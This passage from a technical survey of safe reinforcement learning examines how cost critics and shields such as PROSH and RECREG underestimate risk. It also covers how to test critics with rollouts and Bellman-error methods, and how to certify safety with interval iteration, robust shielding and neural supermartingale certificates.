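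A second step selects the samples with the most uncertain estimates and moves those estimates towards the confident estimates of similar samples. This assumes that similar actions have similar costs, which can be false at the edge of a ledge. Without this step, average costs were higher in all six test tasks.

On one navigation task, Bethell and colleagues compared the critics' cost maps with the true costs. The error in the slope was 0.58 for an ordinary critic, 1.95 for a conservative one and 0.10 for their uncertain safety critic, which supports the complaint about flattening. But the conservative critic had the smallest error in the contrast between safe and unsafe areas, at 0.04 compared with 0.08 for the uncertain safety critic. A threshold shield depends mainly on that contrast. The slope matters more for PROSH, whose backup actor learns from it.

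The table lists the average cost per episode for each critic, with the average reward in brackets.

| Task | Cost limit | Ordinary critic | Conservative critic | Uncertain safety critic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CarGoal1 | 1 | 1.02 (6.60) | 1.03 (6.56) | 0.96 (6.55) |
| CarGoal2 | 5 | 5.65 (7.54) | 5.28 (8.65) | 5.05 (8.84) |
| CarButton1 | 5 | 5.96 (5.12) | 5.57 (5.48) | 6.01 (6.38) |
| CarButton2 | 5 | 4.04 (2.48) | 6.49 (6.45) | 6.32 (7.69) |
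| FetchReach | 5 | 3.18 (1.98) | 3.91 (−1.53) | 3.20 (3.92) |
| HalfCheetah | 0.1 | 0.32 (3.19) | 2.71 (4.13) | 0.20 (3.76) |

These results only weakly support the claim that conservatism stalls learning, since the conservative critic earned more reward than the ordinary one in four of the six tasks. It also had a higher average cost in four of the six, so it was not reliably safer. The uncertain safety critic had the best overall balance, but its average cost exceeded the limit in four tasks. Bethell and colleagues report a reduction of about 40% in violations for CarButton1, measured against an agent without any cost constraint.

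Anyone who wants to use this critic should check the sign of its conservative term in the released code. Minimising the printed loss lowers the estimates for randomly sampled actions and raises them for recorded ones. That is cautious for rewards but optimistic for costs, so Bharadhwaj and colleagues deliberately reversed it. If the printed sign is correct, the critic is least cautious about actions missing from the data.

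### Combining several critics

TD3, a widely used algorithm for continuous actions, trains two reward critics and uses the smaller estimate to avoid overestimating reward. The equivalent for cost is to use the larger estimate. In the example with two actions and errors of ±0.2, the first critic selects the action it rates lower, and the update uses the larger of the two critics' estimates for that action. The result is 0.8 only if both estimates are too low, which has probability 0.75 × 0.5 = 0.375. The average is 1.05, so the bias is now slightly upward. Adding more actions cannot make the average too low, because the second critic's estimate is correct on average for whichever action the first one selects.

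This remedy depends on the two critics making independent errors. If they always make the same error, the larger estimate equals the smaller one and the average is 0.9 again. Gao and colleagues tested the remedy with PID Lagrangian on two navigation tasks, where it reduced the underestimation without eliminating it. They attribute the remaining underestimation to correlation between the networks. The remedy needs only one extra network.

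Guo and colleagues train a larger group of critics, called an ensemble, and use

average estimate + k · standard deviation.

Guo and colleagues borrow an idea from upper confidence bounds. To decide whether a policy's total cost exceeds the limit, they take the average estimate from several critics and add k times the standard deviation. A shield could apply the same formula to single actions. Suppose five critics estimate the risk of an action at 0.03, 0.04, 0.04, 0.04 and 0.05. The average of 0.04 is within a limit of 0.05, but with k = 2 the formula gives 0.053 and the shield blocks the action. Guo and colleagues acknowledge that the added caution leaves fewer policies to choose from.

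The spread measures only disagreement between the critics, so this estimate is not a confidence bound in the statistical sense, despite its name. Suppose the data contain 20 fast crossings of the ledge without a fall. If the true risk were 10% per crossing, a run of 20 without a fall would still occur 12% of the time. Critics trained on these data could all estimate the risk at close to zero. The standard deviation of their estimates would then also be close to zero, and the shield would allow the action for any reasonable k.

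### How PROSH trains its backup critic

PROSH also trains two estimates of the backup cost, Q₁ and Q₂. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues print the following target for both:

c + γ · [ 0.75 · min(Q₁, Q₂) + 0.25 · (Q₁ + Q₂)/2 ].

Both values on the right come from slowly updated copies of the networks, evaluated at the next state and the backup actor's action there, plus a little noise. The smaller estimate has a total weight of 87.5%. The formula comes from WD3, a variant of TD3 for ordinary rewards, and Hamel-De le Court and colleagues chose it to reduce TD3's underestimation.

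Favouring the smaller of the two estimates is cautious when Q is a reward but optimistic when Q is a cost, though less optimistic than using the minimum alone. If the two estimates differ by 0.02 on average, the target is 0.0075 lower than it would be with a plain average. At γ = 0.995, this accumulates to an underestimate of about 1.5, or 15% of a budget of 10.

The printed equations are inconsistent about whether Q is a cost or its negative. The backup actor minimises −E[Q], so if Q were a cost, it would learn to choose the most harmful action. This loss, the minimum in the target and the smaller-of-two step in the paper's description of the shield would all be correct if Q were a negated cost. However, the target adds c, which the paper defines as a non-negative cost, and the formula for λ makes the shield intervene when the proposed budgets are too large, both of which fit a positive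 cost. PROSH kept costs low in most of its experiments, which would be surprising if the backup actor had learned to choose harmful actions, so the mismatch is probably in the printed formulas. The experiment code, which the paper lists as supplementary material, should show which sign it uses.

If costs are stored as positive numbers, the target should use a maximum instead of a minimum, and the backup actor should be trained to minimise E[Q]. The same gap of 0.02 would then raise the estimates by about 1.5 on average, but both networks can still underestimate the cost of the same action.

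PROSH also affects the critic's data by handing some episodes to the backup policy partway through. It does this in every second episode, or every third on the two hardest tasks, at a random step between zero and the average episode length so far. The critic therefore learns about the backup policy from states that the task policy reaches, which is where the shield needs the critic's estimates. If all episodes have the same length, the backup policy controls about a quarter of all training steps, or a sixth when it takes over every third episode. The agent learns less about earning reward from these steps. They also provide little evidence about dangerous actions that neither policy takes, so the critic can keep underestimating the danger of those actions.

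### When an estimate is a true upper bound

For neural networks, none of these remedies ensures that every estimate is at least as high as the true cost. An agent that can count outcomes separately for each state and action can compute a true upper bound at a chosen level of confidence. After 20 fast crossings without a fall, the standard 95% upper limit on the risk of a fall is 13.9%. A shield that used this limit would block the fast crossing, even if every critic in the ensemble rated it safe.

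Yu, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Improved Regret Bound for Safe Reinforcement Learning via Tighter Cost Pessimism*, show that deliberately high cost estimates can support a guarantee that no episode violates the constraint, even when the algorithm starts without knowing the transition probabilities. The result covers environments with finitely many states and actions and episodes of fixed length.

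These limits require a lot of data. The robot needs 59 crossings without a fall to bring the 95% upper limit for the slow crossing below 5%, and the shield cannot approve the action on this evidence until then. If the limits have to hold for 1,000 combinations of state and action at once, each combination needs 194 trials without a failure. A robot with continuous sensor readings almost never returns to exactly the same state, so it cannot collect that many trials for each combination without an assumption about how much the risk can differ between similar states.

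## Measuring the critic's error from data

None of these training methods guarantees an accurate neural network critic, so a builder has to test the finished one. The most direct test is to run the backup policy from chosen states and compare the realised cost with the critic's prediction. With enough runs, this bounds the error at those states, but the error may be larger elsewhere.

### Comparing predictions with rollouts

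The test needs a simulator that can restart from any saved state, or a machine that operators can return to the same situation many times.

1. Freeze the backup policy and the critic. If training continues, the results describe an older critic.
2. Choose the states and actions to test before looking at any results, and keep them out of the critic's training data.
3. From each state, take the chosen action once and then follow the backup policy, recording the cost of every step.
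4. Multiply the cost at step t by γᵗ, with the critic's own discount factor, and add up the results.
5. Repeat the rollout, average the totals and subtract the critic's prediction. A positive difference means that the critic underestimates the cost.

Morimura (2026), in *Error-Guided Bellman Calibration for Semi-Offline Value Estimation*, explains why a single step is not enough to measure the critic's prediction error. The realised total minus the prediction equals that error on average, but the one-step difference that critics train on averages to the Bellman error, which can be much smaller. The rollout must also be long enough to include nearly all of the discounted cost. At γ = 0.995 and a cost of at most 1 per step, stopping after 1,000 steps can leave out a discounted cost of 1.3, and it takes about 1,800 steps to bring the omitted part below 0.025.

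This procedure measures the cost of one fixed backup policy, not the lowest cost that any policy could achieve, because a rollout shows only the cost of the policy that ran. Suppose the critic predicts 2 and the rollouts average 5. Either the critic underestimates the minimum, or a better policy could achieve 2. If the critic instead predicts 8, it overestimates the minimum by at least 3, since the backup policy achieves 5.

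The error Δ in the PROSH theorem is the distance to the minimal cost, so rollouts alone cannot give an upper bound on it. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues report reward and cost over three random seeds. These results are evidence about the trained agents, but they don't measure Δ.

As on the icy path, the gap between the predicted cost of 2 and the realised cost of 5 is a problem for the shield whichever explanation is right. The gap also gives a lower bound on the one-sided Bellman error σ. It is the discounted sum of the one-step shortfalls along the rollout, so it can't exceed σ/(1 − γ). At γ = 0.995, a gap of 3 means σ is at least 0.015. Rollouts can therefore show that a claimed value of σ is too low, but they can't confirm that it holds for all states.

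### How many rollouts a claim needs

Hoeffding's inequality gives a sample size that is valid for any distribution of costs within a known range. If the total cost lies between 0 and R, estimating its average to within t at 95% confidence takes

n = R² · ln(40) / (2t²)

independent rollouts. With R = 200 and t = 0.025, the error that doubled a budget of 10 in the PROSH example, n is about 118 million for a single state and action. A robot that takes 50 actions a second would need about 135 years to complete them at 1,800 steps each.

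The number is so large because the inequality has to hold even if rare rollouts cost 200. Better information about the spread of costs reduces the number. Maurer and Pontil (2009), in *Empirical Bernstein Bounds and Sample Variance Penalization*, compare Hoeffding's inequality with one that uses the true variance and prove another that uses the sample variance. The table applies these inequalities to one state and action at 95% confidence.

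| Claim | What the builder knows | Rollouts |
|---|---|---|
| Average cost to within 0.025 | Costs lie between 0 and 200 | 118 million |
| The same | Costs lie between 0 and 200, and the measured standard deviation is 1 | 123,000 |
| The same | Costs lie between 0 and 200, and the true standard deviation is 1 | 28,000 |
| Average cost over the next 25 steps to within 0.025 | Each step costs at most 1 | 1.8 million |
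| Probability of failure to within 0.025 | Each run either fails or does not | 2,951 |
| Probability of failure below 0.00005 | No run in the sample failed | 59,914 |

The textbook formula, which treats the sample average as normally distributed, would require only about 6,100 rollouts for a standard deviation of 1, but it is unreliable when disasters are rare. If one rollout in 10,000 has a cost of 200, these rollouts add 0.02 to the average, and a sample of 6,100 contains none of them more than half the time. The measured standard deviation is then too low as well.

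Limiting the horizon can reduce the number of rollouts needed, because that number grows with the square of the range of possible total costs. The result then covers only costs within that horizon, so a 25-step test would miss an unavoidable crash at step 40. If both the simulator and the backup policy are deterministic, one sufficiently long rollout gives the exact cost.

The last row applies to a RECREG shield that spreads a risk of 0.05 evenly over 1,000 steps. The number follows from (1 − p)ⁿ ≤ 0.05 with p = 0.00005. To allow one failure in the sample, the builder must plan about 95,000 runs from the start. Adding runs only after a failure weakens the stated confidence.

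All these figures are for one state-action pair. If the claims must hold for 1,000 pairs at once with 95% confidence, the Hoeffding figure rises from 118 million to 339 million rollouts per pair, or 339 billion in total. Most of the increase in the total comes from the number of pairs, since the stricter confidence level needed for each pair less than triples its rollouts.

### Why a small training loss is weak evidence

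Critics train on the temporal-difference (TD) error, the gap between the current prediction and the observed cost plus the discounted prediction for the next state. Both predictions come from the critic or a recent copy of it. A small TD error shows that the two predictions are consistent, but both can be wrong.

Fujimoto, Meger and colleagues (2022) show in *Why Should I Trust You, Bellman?* that, for a critic of a fixed policy, the Bellman error equals the critic's error at the current state and action minus γ times its average error at the next one. Errors with the same sign therefore partly cancel. At γ = 0.99, a critic that is wrong by 100 in the same direction everywhere has a Bellman error of size 1. A critic whose errors are randomly +1 or −1 has the same average size of Bellman error, although its predictions are a hundred times closer to the truth.

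For PROSH, this cancellation is partly legitimate, since a uniform underestimate does little harm there. With a fixed risk threshold, however, the same underestimate can put every dangerous action below the limit.

Missing data is a more serious problem. Suppose the training data show a robot stepping onto a bridge at no cost, but never crossing it. The true expected cost of crossing is 1. A critic that assigns 0 to both the step and the crossing has no Bellman error on the recorded data, and neither does one that assigns 0.5 to the crossing and γ · 0.5 to the step. Fujimoto and colleagues prove that when the data are missing even one transition the policy would later reach, infinitely many wrong critics satisfy the Bellman equation exactly on the recorded data. A shield can create such gaps by blocking the actions that would have filled them.

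The experiments used five simulated walking and running tasks. The critics predicted the reward of an expert policy from its own data or from data with added noise. One method minimised the Bellman error directly. The other, fitted Q-evaluation, repeatedly fitted the critic to targets from an older copy of itself, which is how many backup critics are trained. The table gives the Bellman error as a mean square and the value error as a percentage of the average true value.

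| Task and data | Direct: Bellman error | Direct: value error | Fitted: Bellman error | Fitted: value error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah, expert's own data | 0.96 | 3% | 38.96 | 3% |
| HalfCheetah, noise level 0.1 | 2.02 | 36% | 1,375.71 | 13% |
| HalfCheetah, noise level 0.5 | 0.09 | 50% | 144.04 | 25% |
| Humanoid, expert's own data | 1.11 | 6% | 45.58 | 2% |
| Humanoid, noise level 0.5 | 0.07 | 63% | 483.69 | 10% |

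With the noisiest Humanoid data, the direct method's Bellman error was almost 7,000 times smaller, but its predictions were six times further from the true values. Such reversals can also happen when no data is missing. When Fujimoto and colleagues trained and tested on one complete HalfCheetah run of 1,000 steps, the direct method had an average absolute Bellman error of 0.41 and a value error of 23.39. A critic trained on the realised totals had a Bellman error of 2.76 and a value error of 2.75.

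The Bellman error was more informative for comparing critics from the same method on the expert's own data. For the direct method, its correlation with value error ranged from 0.74 to 0.99 across the five tasks. On data with a noise level of 0.1, the correlation was negative in all five tasks.

Random transitions also distort squared TD error as a measure of the critic's accuracy. Suppose an action leads with equal probability to a state where the unavoidable cost is 0 or one where it is 1. Without discounting, the correct predictions are 0.5 for the action and 0 and 1 for the two states. The squared TD errors of this correct critic add up to 0.25 per run. A critic that also predicts 0.5 for the action, but wrongly predicts 0.25 and 0.75 for the states, has a total of only 0.125. Its total is lower because its predictions vary less, even though it underestimates the cost of the bad state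 by 0.25.

Held-out data can reveal overfitting, but it does not remove this distortion. Training can lower the TD error on its own data while raising it on new data, which *Compute-Optimal Scaling for Value-Based Deep RL* (2025) calls TD-overfitting. Each update also changes the targets for transitions that the critic has not seen. *Efficient Deep Reinforcement Learning Requires Regulating Overfitting* (Li, Kumar and colleagues, 2023) found that high TD error on held-out transitions was the main cause of poor performance in its simulated control tasks, and successfully used this error to choose between training settings. Held-out TD error can help a builder tune a critic, but it doesn't measure how far the chosen critic's cost estimates are from the true costs.

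### Better estimates of the Bellman error

In *Revisiting Bellman Errors for Offline Model Selection*, Zitovsky, de Marchi and colleagues (2023) argue that researchers gave up on Bellman errors too early. Their method, Supervised Bellman Validation, trains a second network to predict the average target for each state and action, then compares the critic with this average instead of with single noisy outcomes. If the second network is accurate, this removes the distortion from random transitions.

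They tested the method by using it to choose five networks from 100 trained networks for each of four Atari games. On a scale from the worst possible selection (0%) to the best (100%), the method's selections scored between 65% and 95%, while those based on the raw squared TD error scored between 47% and 87%. In a small test environment, the raw error became less useful as randomness increased, while the new method remained stable.

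This answers only part of the earlier criticism. The environments of Fujimoto and colleagues were deterministic, so random transitions cannot have caused their results. To deal with missing data, Zitovsky and colleagues assume that every state-action pair makes up at least a share ψ of the data. The root-mean-square critic error is then at most the root-mean-square Bellman error divided by (√ψ · (1 − γ)). With 10,000 equally common pairs and γ = 0.995, a Bellman error of 0.001 guarantees only that the critic error is at most 20. The bound has to be that loose because one pair could have a Bellman error of 0.1 while the others have none. If the agent stays at that pair, the error accumulates to 0.1/0.005 = 20.

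The Atari scores also measure how well the chosen networks play, and playing well is a weaker requirement than estimating cost accurately. *Don't Trade Off Safety* (2025) points out that a reward critic does no harm as long as it ranks the actions correctly, whereas a critic that underestimates cost can make a policy unsafe. In *When is Offline Policy Selection Sample Efficient for Reinforcement Learning?*, Liu and Patterson (2023) conclude that selection by Bellman error can need less data than estimating each policy's value, but only under stronger conditions.

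Later methods avoid the second network. Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Model Selection for Off-policy Evaluation*, multiply each candidate's TD errors by the predictions of all the candidates and average the products. Random noise cancels out in these averages because the method does not square it. The method selects the candidate whose largest average is closest to zero. The guarantee assumes that one candidate is exactly right and that the data cover the relevant states well enough.

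van der Laan, Syrgkanis and Kallus (2026), in *Model Selection for Off-Policy Evaluation via Bellman Tournaments*, multiply by the differences between candidates instead, and their guarantees no longer require a correct candidate. They also show that a normalised version of the earlier method can choose badly if the candidates differ mainly in rare states that the validation data miss. Those are often the states that matter for safety. Moreover, both methods only pick the best critic available, which may still be far too inaccurate for a shield.

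Calibration is similarly limited because a calibrated critic is right only on average over all states with the same prediction. Suppose it predicts a risk of 0.04 for a group of actions, half of which have a risk of 0 and half a risk of 0.08. The critic is calibrated, but a shield with a threshold of 0.05 allows every action in the group, including those with a risk of 0.08. *Bellman Calibration for V-Learning in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2025) explains that calibration can correct a systematic error in such a group but can't distinguish between its members. Morimura therefore uses a small sample from the policy under test to estimate where the predictions are wrong, and groups states by this estimated error rather than by the prediction itself. His error bounds are still averages and depend on how well the data cover the states.

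### What the largest Bellman error proves

The picture changes if someone knows the Bellman error for every state and action, including those missing from the data. Fujimoto and colleagues prove that

largest Bellman error / (1 + γ) ≤ largest critic error ≤ largest Bellman error / (1 − γ).

The same inequalities hold for a critic of the minimal cost. At γ = 0.995, the critic error is between 0.5 and 200 times the largest Bellman error. The inequalities therefore guarantee a critic error of at most 0.025 only if the Bellman error is at most 0.000125 everywhere.

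A builder who knows the largest Bellman error should put it directly into the slack formula σ/(1 − γ). A largest error of 0.01 then gives a slack of at most 2. Converting the Bellman error into a critic error of up to 2 first, and then applying 2Δ/(1 − γ), gives a useless slack of 800. Establishing the maximum over all states and actions is difficult, because a finite sample is not enough without further assumptions or a proof that covers whole regions.

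### Average error, largest error and the task policy

Random testing can show that large errors are rare in the tested population. Suppose a builder draws 3,000 state-action pairs from separate runs of the shielded agent, accurately measures the critic's error on each, and finds no underestimate above the tolerance. With 95% confidence, such errors affect less than 0.1% of the agent's steps. That still allows an average of up to one such error per 1,000-step episode, and the test doesn't limit how large that error could be.

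The shield makes matters worse by selecting for underestimates. Suppose 1,000 actions each have a true cost of 12, and the shield permits any action with an estimated cost of up to 10. If the critic's errors are independent and normally distributed, with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 1, the shield will permit about 23 of the actions. The critic's average error over all the actions is zero, but it underestimates the cost of the permitted ones by an average of 2.4.

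The task policy adds a second round of selection, because it is trained to choose the most rewarding actions among those the shield allows. In PROSH, the training signal for the task policy passes through the shield's formulas, including the one for the probability of the backup action. Lower cost estimates leave the task policy with more control, so training favours actions to which the critic assigns a low cost, whether or not their true cost is low. Gao and colleagues similarly warn that underestimation can make an agent explore dangerous regions too much. Once the builder freezes the critic, the resulting harm no longer corrects its estimates.

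A test on random states, or on states from an early task policy, can therefore greatly underestimate the critic's error in the deployed system. *Certified Safety Curation* (Haroon and Fleming, 2026) reports a related failure with a learned safety score, which was used to select recorded runs for a policy to imitate. The score's accuracy on held-out data did not predict how safe the resulting policy was. On one swimming task, the average cost was 59 against a budget of 20.

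### A test plan for a backup critic

The builder should draw one set of test pairs at random from runs of the final shielded agent and a second set from places where an underestimate is likely or would do the most damage:

- actions whose estimated cost is just within the limit, especially those with high reward;
- states shortly before earlier failures or near misses;
- states with little training data or strong disagreement between several critics;
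- states where the backup policy has just taken over;
- transitions in the logs where the cost plus the discounted next prediction is well above the current prediction;
- pairs that a search program finds by looking for high reward at a low predicted cost.

The second set deliberately contains too many difficult cases, so it can't be used to calculate an overall average. Its results belong in a separate table for each group. The largest measured gap should also be measured again with fresh rollouts, because with 1,000 pairs, 100 rollouts per pair and a standard deviation of 1, even a perfect critic would appear to be wrong by about 0.3 on at least one pair by chance.

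The report on the test should give the largest confirmed underestimate with its confidence interval, the number of pairs and rollouts, the horizon, the discount factor and the number of failures. It should also say whether the rollouts ran on the real machine, because simulated rollouts measure the critic's error only in the simulated environment. *Stochastic Minimum-Cost Reach-Avoid Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses a helpful format, listing average costs separately for safe runs, unsafe runs and all runs. Its safe runs end when the task is complete, while unsafe runs accumulate cost over the full horizon, so readers also need the run lengths.

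If the task policy is final, the builder should also test the whole shielded agent. With discounted costs between 0 and 200, about 60,000 independent episodes are enough to conclude, with 95% confidence, that the expected cost is at most 1 above the measured average. An average of 8.5 would then support a limit of 10. This test does not depend on the critic's accuracy, but its result does not apply to any other task policy, including a later version of the one tested.

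Any of the following results should stop deployment:

- **A confirmed gap is larger than the safety margin.** If realised cost exceeds the prediction by 3 and the margin is 2, the slack can be at least 3, and the theorem no longer supports the limit.
- **The backup policy is too costly.** If its measured cost from the start exceeds the limit, the shield has no adequate fallback.
- **A run fails in a test that allowed no failures.** The builder has to find the cause and plan a new test.
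- **The data are inconclusive.** An upper confidence bound above the limit counts as a failed test, even if the average is below it.

Haroon and Fleming's procedure checks a sample of 200 labelled runs and certifies a selection of training runs only if the sample shows, at 90% confidence, that at most 25% of the selection is unsafe. It certified a selection for four of fifteen tasks. The procedure tests the strictest selection first, moves to looser ones in a fixed order and stops at the first that fails. A builder can test safety margins in the same way, from the largest to the smallest, without needing a stricter confidence level for each test.

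Retraining after a failed test requires fresh test data and a record of all earlier attempts. A test with a 5% chance of passing an unsafe critic has a 64% chance of passing at least one of twenty such critics.

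## Certifying the critic over a whole set of states

Unlike tests on sampled states, a certificate can bound σ, the one-sided Bellman error in the SAILR and PROSH guarantees, because it is a proof that the inequality behind σ holds at every point of a region. The difficulty of that proof depends mostly on what the builder knows about the environment's dynamics.

### Checking three states by hand

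Suppose a robot starts at a gate. When it walks on, it has an 80% chance of reaching a ledge and a 20% chance of reaching a patch of ice. On the ledge, it has a 1% chance of falling if it goes slowly and a 10% chance if it goes fast. If it doesn't fall, it reaches its destination. On the ice, it has a 5% chance of falling, a 45% chance of sliding back to the gate and a 50% chance of reaching its destination. A fall incurs a cost of 1 and ends the run.

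Without discounting, the critic's values are probabilities of falling. When σ = 0, each value must be at least the immediate risk plus the average, over the possible next states, of the lowest critic value in each state.

| State and action | Critic's value | Immediate risk plus average next value | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gate, walk on | 0.02 | 0.8 × 0.01 + 0.2 × 0.05 = 0.018 | holds |
| Ledge, slow | 0.01 | 0.01 | holds |
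| Ledge, fast | 0.10 | 0.10 | holds |
| Ice, walk on | 0.05 | 0.05 + 0.45 × 0.02 = 0.059 | fails by 0.009 |

The critic's value for the ice leaves out the risk the robot faces after sliding back. Rollouts from the gate would not expose this, because the true risk there is 0.0198 and the critic predicts 0.02.

Raising the value for the ice to 0.06 fixes the failed inequality. It also raises the right-hand side for the gate to 0.8 × 0.01 + 0.2 × 0.06 = 0.02. The gate's value is still at least that large, so all four inequalities now hold. Raising the ice's value to 0.07 would have raised the gate's right-hand side to 0.022, and the gate's value would have had to rise too. After each repair, the builder has to recheck every state that leads to the changed one.

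The region must also be closed. If the robot could slide through a door into a yard that the proof does not cover, the builder would have to extend the proof to the yard or count the door as a failure with a value of 1.

### With a known finite model

When the builder knows all the transition probabilities, software can find values that pass this check. In *Probabilistic Shielding*, Hamel-De le Court and colleagues use interval iteration, which runs ordinary value iteration from below and a second calculation from above. In the example, the upper calculation starts all three states at 1. After six rounds, the two calculations place the gate's risk between 0.0197 and 0.0205. The upper values never rise from one round to the next, so they satisfy the inequality at every stage, and stopping early gives a looser but still valid bound.

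The software first has to find any loops in which the agent can stay forever and merge or remove them. Otherwise, if every state in such a loop has the value 1, the upper calculation keeps deriving each state's value from the others and never decreases. In the environments that Hamel-De le Court and colleagues tested, these loops were trivial.

The shield then divides its risk budget, which starts at the limit p, among the possible next states, and each state must receive at least its certified bound. Suppose p is 0.03 at the gate. The ice must receive at least 0.06, which uses 0.2 × 0.06 = 0.012 of the budget. That leaves 0.018/0.8 = 0.0225 for the ledge, so the robot may go fast about 14% of the time there.

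Under the theorem, every memoryless policy in the shielded environment, including all those the agent tries during training, has a probability of at most p of ever reaching an unsafe state. The certified bound at the start must not exceed p. A loose bound reduces only the reward. Even with the exact risk for the ice, 0.0589, the robot could go fast only about 14% of the time.

RECREG's exact mode relies on the same kind of computation. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues applied it to environments with 81 to more than 100,000 states, using risk limits from 0.1% to 5%. The largest was a version of Pacman in which the model included Pacman and the ghost but not the coins, which do not affect danger. The shielded agents stayed within their risk limits throughout training. They usually learned slightly more slowly than unshielded agents, and much more slowly where the direct route led through lava.

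### With a model known only within bounds

Since a wrong probability would void this proof, Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, replace each probability with an interval estimated from data. The certificate must then hold for the most harmful probabilities within the intervals:

β(s) ≥ minₐ max over permitted probabilities of E[ β(s′) ].

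Suppose the builder knows the gate and the ledge exactly, but the data for the ice allow a probability of up to 7% for falling and up to 48% for sliding back. With the repaired values, the right-hand side for the ice is 0.07 + 0.48 × 0.02 = 0.0796, which exceeds the repaired value of 0.06, so the check fails. Values of 0.082 for the ice and 0.025 for the gate pass. With a limit of 0.03, the robot may then go fast on the ledge only about 8% of the time instead of 14%. With a limit of 0.02, no shield exists until more data narrow the intervals.

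The intervals come from the Clopper-Pearson formula, a standard way of bounding a probability from a count. The method divides the permitted 5% error among all transitions so that, with 95% confidence, every interval is correct. A policy that obeys the shield is then guaranteed to meet the limit in the true environment, unless the data produced an incorrect interval.

No amount of data can prove that a transition never occurs, so the builder must know which transitions are possible or assume a minimum probability for any transition that exists. Rare dangers also keep the intervals wide. If the intervals must cover 10,000 transitions, a possible fall that never occurs in 20,000 trials could still have a probability of about 0.0006. At that probability, a run that took this risk 100 times would have about a 6% chance of failing.

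Hamel-De le Court and colleagues drew between 10 and 20,000 samples for each state-action pair from a simulator. At 20,000 samples, their gridworld with 225 cells and five actions needs 22.5 million simulated steps. The largest model they certified had 4,950 states, after they added an automaton that tracked whether the agent reached a medic in time after touching a bomb.

With too few samples, the method sometimes could not build a shield. With more data, the agents earned more reward, and their measured safety stayed above the required level. Shields that treated the estimated probabilities as exact often fell below that level with small and medium samples. However, these experiments are weaker evidence for the robust shield than its proof, because each evaluation used only 15 episodes, too few to distinguish 95% safety from 99%, and four of the six tasks allowed a 50% probability of violation.

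### Neural certificates for continuous states

A neural critic for a continuous system must satisfy infinitely many inequalities. The usual approach is to train a second network as a supermartingale, a quantity whose expected next value never exceeds its current value. *Stability Verification in Stochastic Control Systems via Neural Network Supermartingales* (2021) used such networks to prove that a policy stabilises a system despite noise.

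That proof did not limit the risk of passing through an unsafe state on the way. Žikelić, Lechner and colleagues (2022), in *Learning Control Policies for Stochastic Systems with Reach-avoid Guarantees*, added this with a reach-avoid supermartingale. To prove that a policy reaches its target safely with a probability of at least p, their function V must satisfy four conditions:

- V(s) ≥ 0 everywhere.
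- V(s) ≤ 1 in every starting state.
- V(s) ≥ 1/(1 − p) in every unsafe state.
- E[ V(s′) ] ≤ V(s) − ε, for some fixed ε > 0, in every state outside the target where V(s) ≤ 1/(1 − p).

For p = 0.99, V would have to grow from at most 1 to at least 100 before the system became unsafe. A non-negative quantity that falls on average has at most a 1% chance of growing a hundredfold. The bound has no time limit, so it also covers dangers beyond any fixed horizon.

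A verifier cannot visit every state, so it lays a grid over the state space and requires a larger decrease at the grid points. The extra amount depends on Lipschitz constants, which limit how much a function's output can change per unit of change in its input. If every state is within a distance τ of a grid point, the verifier checks

E[ V(s′) ] < V(s) − τK, with K = L_V · ( L_f · (L_π + 1) + 1 ).

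Here L_V, L_f and L_π are the constants for the certificate, the dynamics and the policy. Moving from a grid point to a nearby state changes V(s) by at most τL_V. Because both the state and the policy's action change, the next state shifts by at most τL_f(L_π + 1), and its V-value changes by at most L_V times that. These two bounds on the change in V add up to τK, so if the stricter condition holds at the grid points, the original one holds everywhere between them.

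Training and checking then alternate:

1. The learner trains the policy and a candidate certificate to satisfy the conditions at sampled states.
2. The verifier divides the possible noise into small cells, computes an upper bound on E[ V(s′) ] at each grid point, and checks every condition.
3. If a check fails, the learner receives the failing states as counterexamples, and the verifier refines the grid.
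4. The loop ends with a proof or runs out of time. A timeout means that the result is unknown, since the policy may still be safe.

Žikelić and colleagues allowed three hours per task. They proved success probabilities of 93.3% for a simple system with two state variables, 92.1% for an inverted pendulum and 90.4% for collision avoidance. They found no certificate for any of the three tasks when they started from poorly trained policies and kept them fixed. Letting the loop adjust those policies produced certificates for two of the tasks, at 96.7% and 80.9%. A builder may therefore have to retrain the backup policy to certify it.

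### Why dimensions and small risks are expensive

The number of grid cells grows very quickly with the number of state variables. Suppose each variable ranges from 0 to 1 and τ must be 0.001, where distance is the sum of the differences in all variables. The grid needs a million cells for two variables, 3.4 billion for three and 16 trillion for four.

A smaller permitted risk requires an even finer grid. V must rise from 1 at the starting states to 1/(1 − p) at the unsafe ones, so its Lipschitz constant is at least (1/(1 − p) − 1)/d, where d is the distance between them. At a distance of 1, this is 99 for p = 99% and 999,999 for p = 99.9999%. Žikelić and colleagues and *Compositional Policy Learning in Stochastic Control Systems with Formal Guarantees* (2023) penalise large Lipschitz constants in training, which allows a coarser grid but cannot bring the constant below this minimum.

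In *Policy Verification in Stochastic Dynamical Systems Using Logarithmic Neural Certificates*, Badings, Koops and colleagues (2024) get around the minimum by training the network to represent the logarithm of V. For p = 99.9999%, the network's output then has to rise by only 13.8 instead of almost a million. They also calculate tighter Lipschitz bounds for the networks, reducing the bound from 10 to 4 in a small example. Their verifier refines the grid only around failing points, and stops as soon as it finds a state that violates the original condition, because no finer grid could help there.

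With these changes, Badings and colleagues proved a success probability of 99.9999% for all four of their tasks with two state variables, in about three minutes or less on average. With three variables, one task reached 99.9999% in under eight minutes, while the other reached 99.99% in about seven minutes but did not reach 99.9999%. In preliminary tests with four variables, the method proved 99.99% within 90 minutes for five of ten random seeds. All of these tests ran on a server with one high-end graphics card. For comparison, a standard quadrotor model has twelve state variables.

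Policies trained longer for reward tended to take slightly longer to verify. Badings and colleagues suggest that such policies may be overtrained, which is a reason to stop training the backup policy early.

### Other ways to check a neural network

A verifier can also bound the network's output over a whole cell. *Neural Continuous-Time Supermartingale Certificates* (2024) does this for continuous-time systems by passing intervals through the network layer by layer. Its examples include an inverted pendulum with random disturbances.

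For systems without noise, the certificate is usually a control barrier function B. The states with B ≥ 0 form the certified set, which must lie inside the safe set. At each of them, some available control must keep B from falling too fast:

rate of change of B + α(B) ≥ 0,

where α is an increasing function with α(0) = 0. At the edge of the set B is 0, so the control must be able to stop B from falling any further. The set thus plays the same part as the states with V ≥ 0 in Hamilton-Jacobi reachability.

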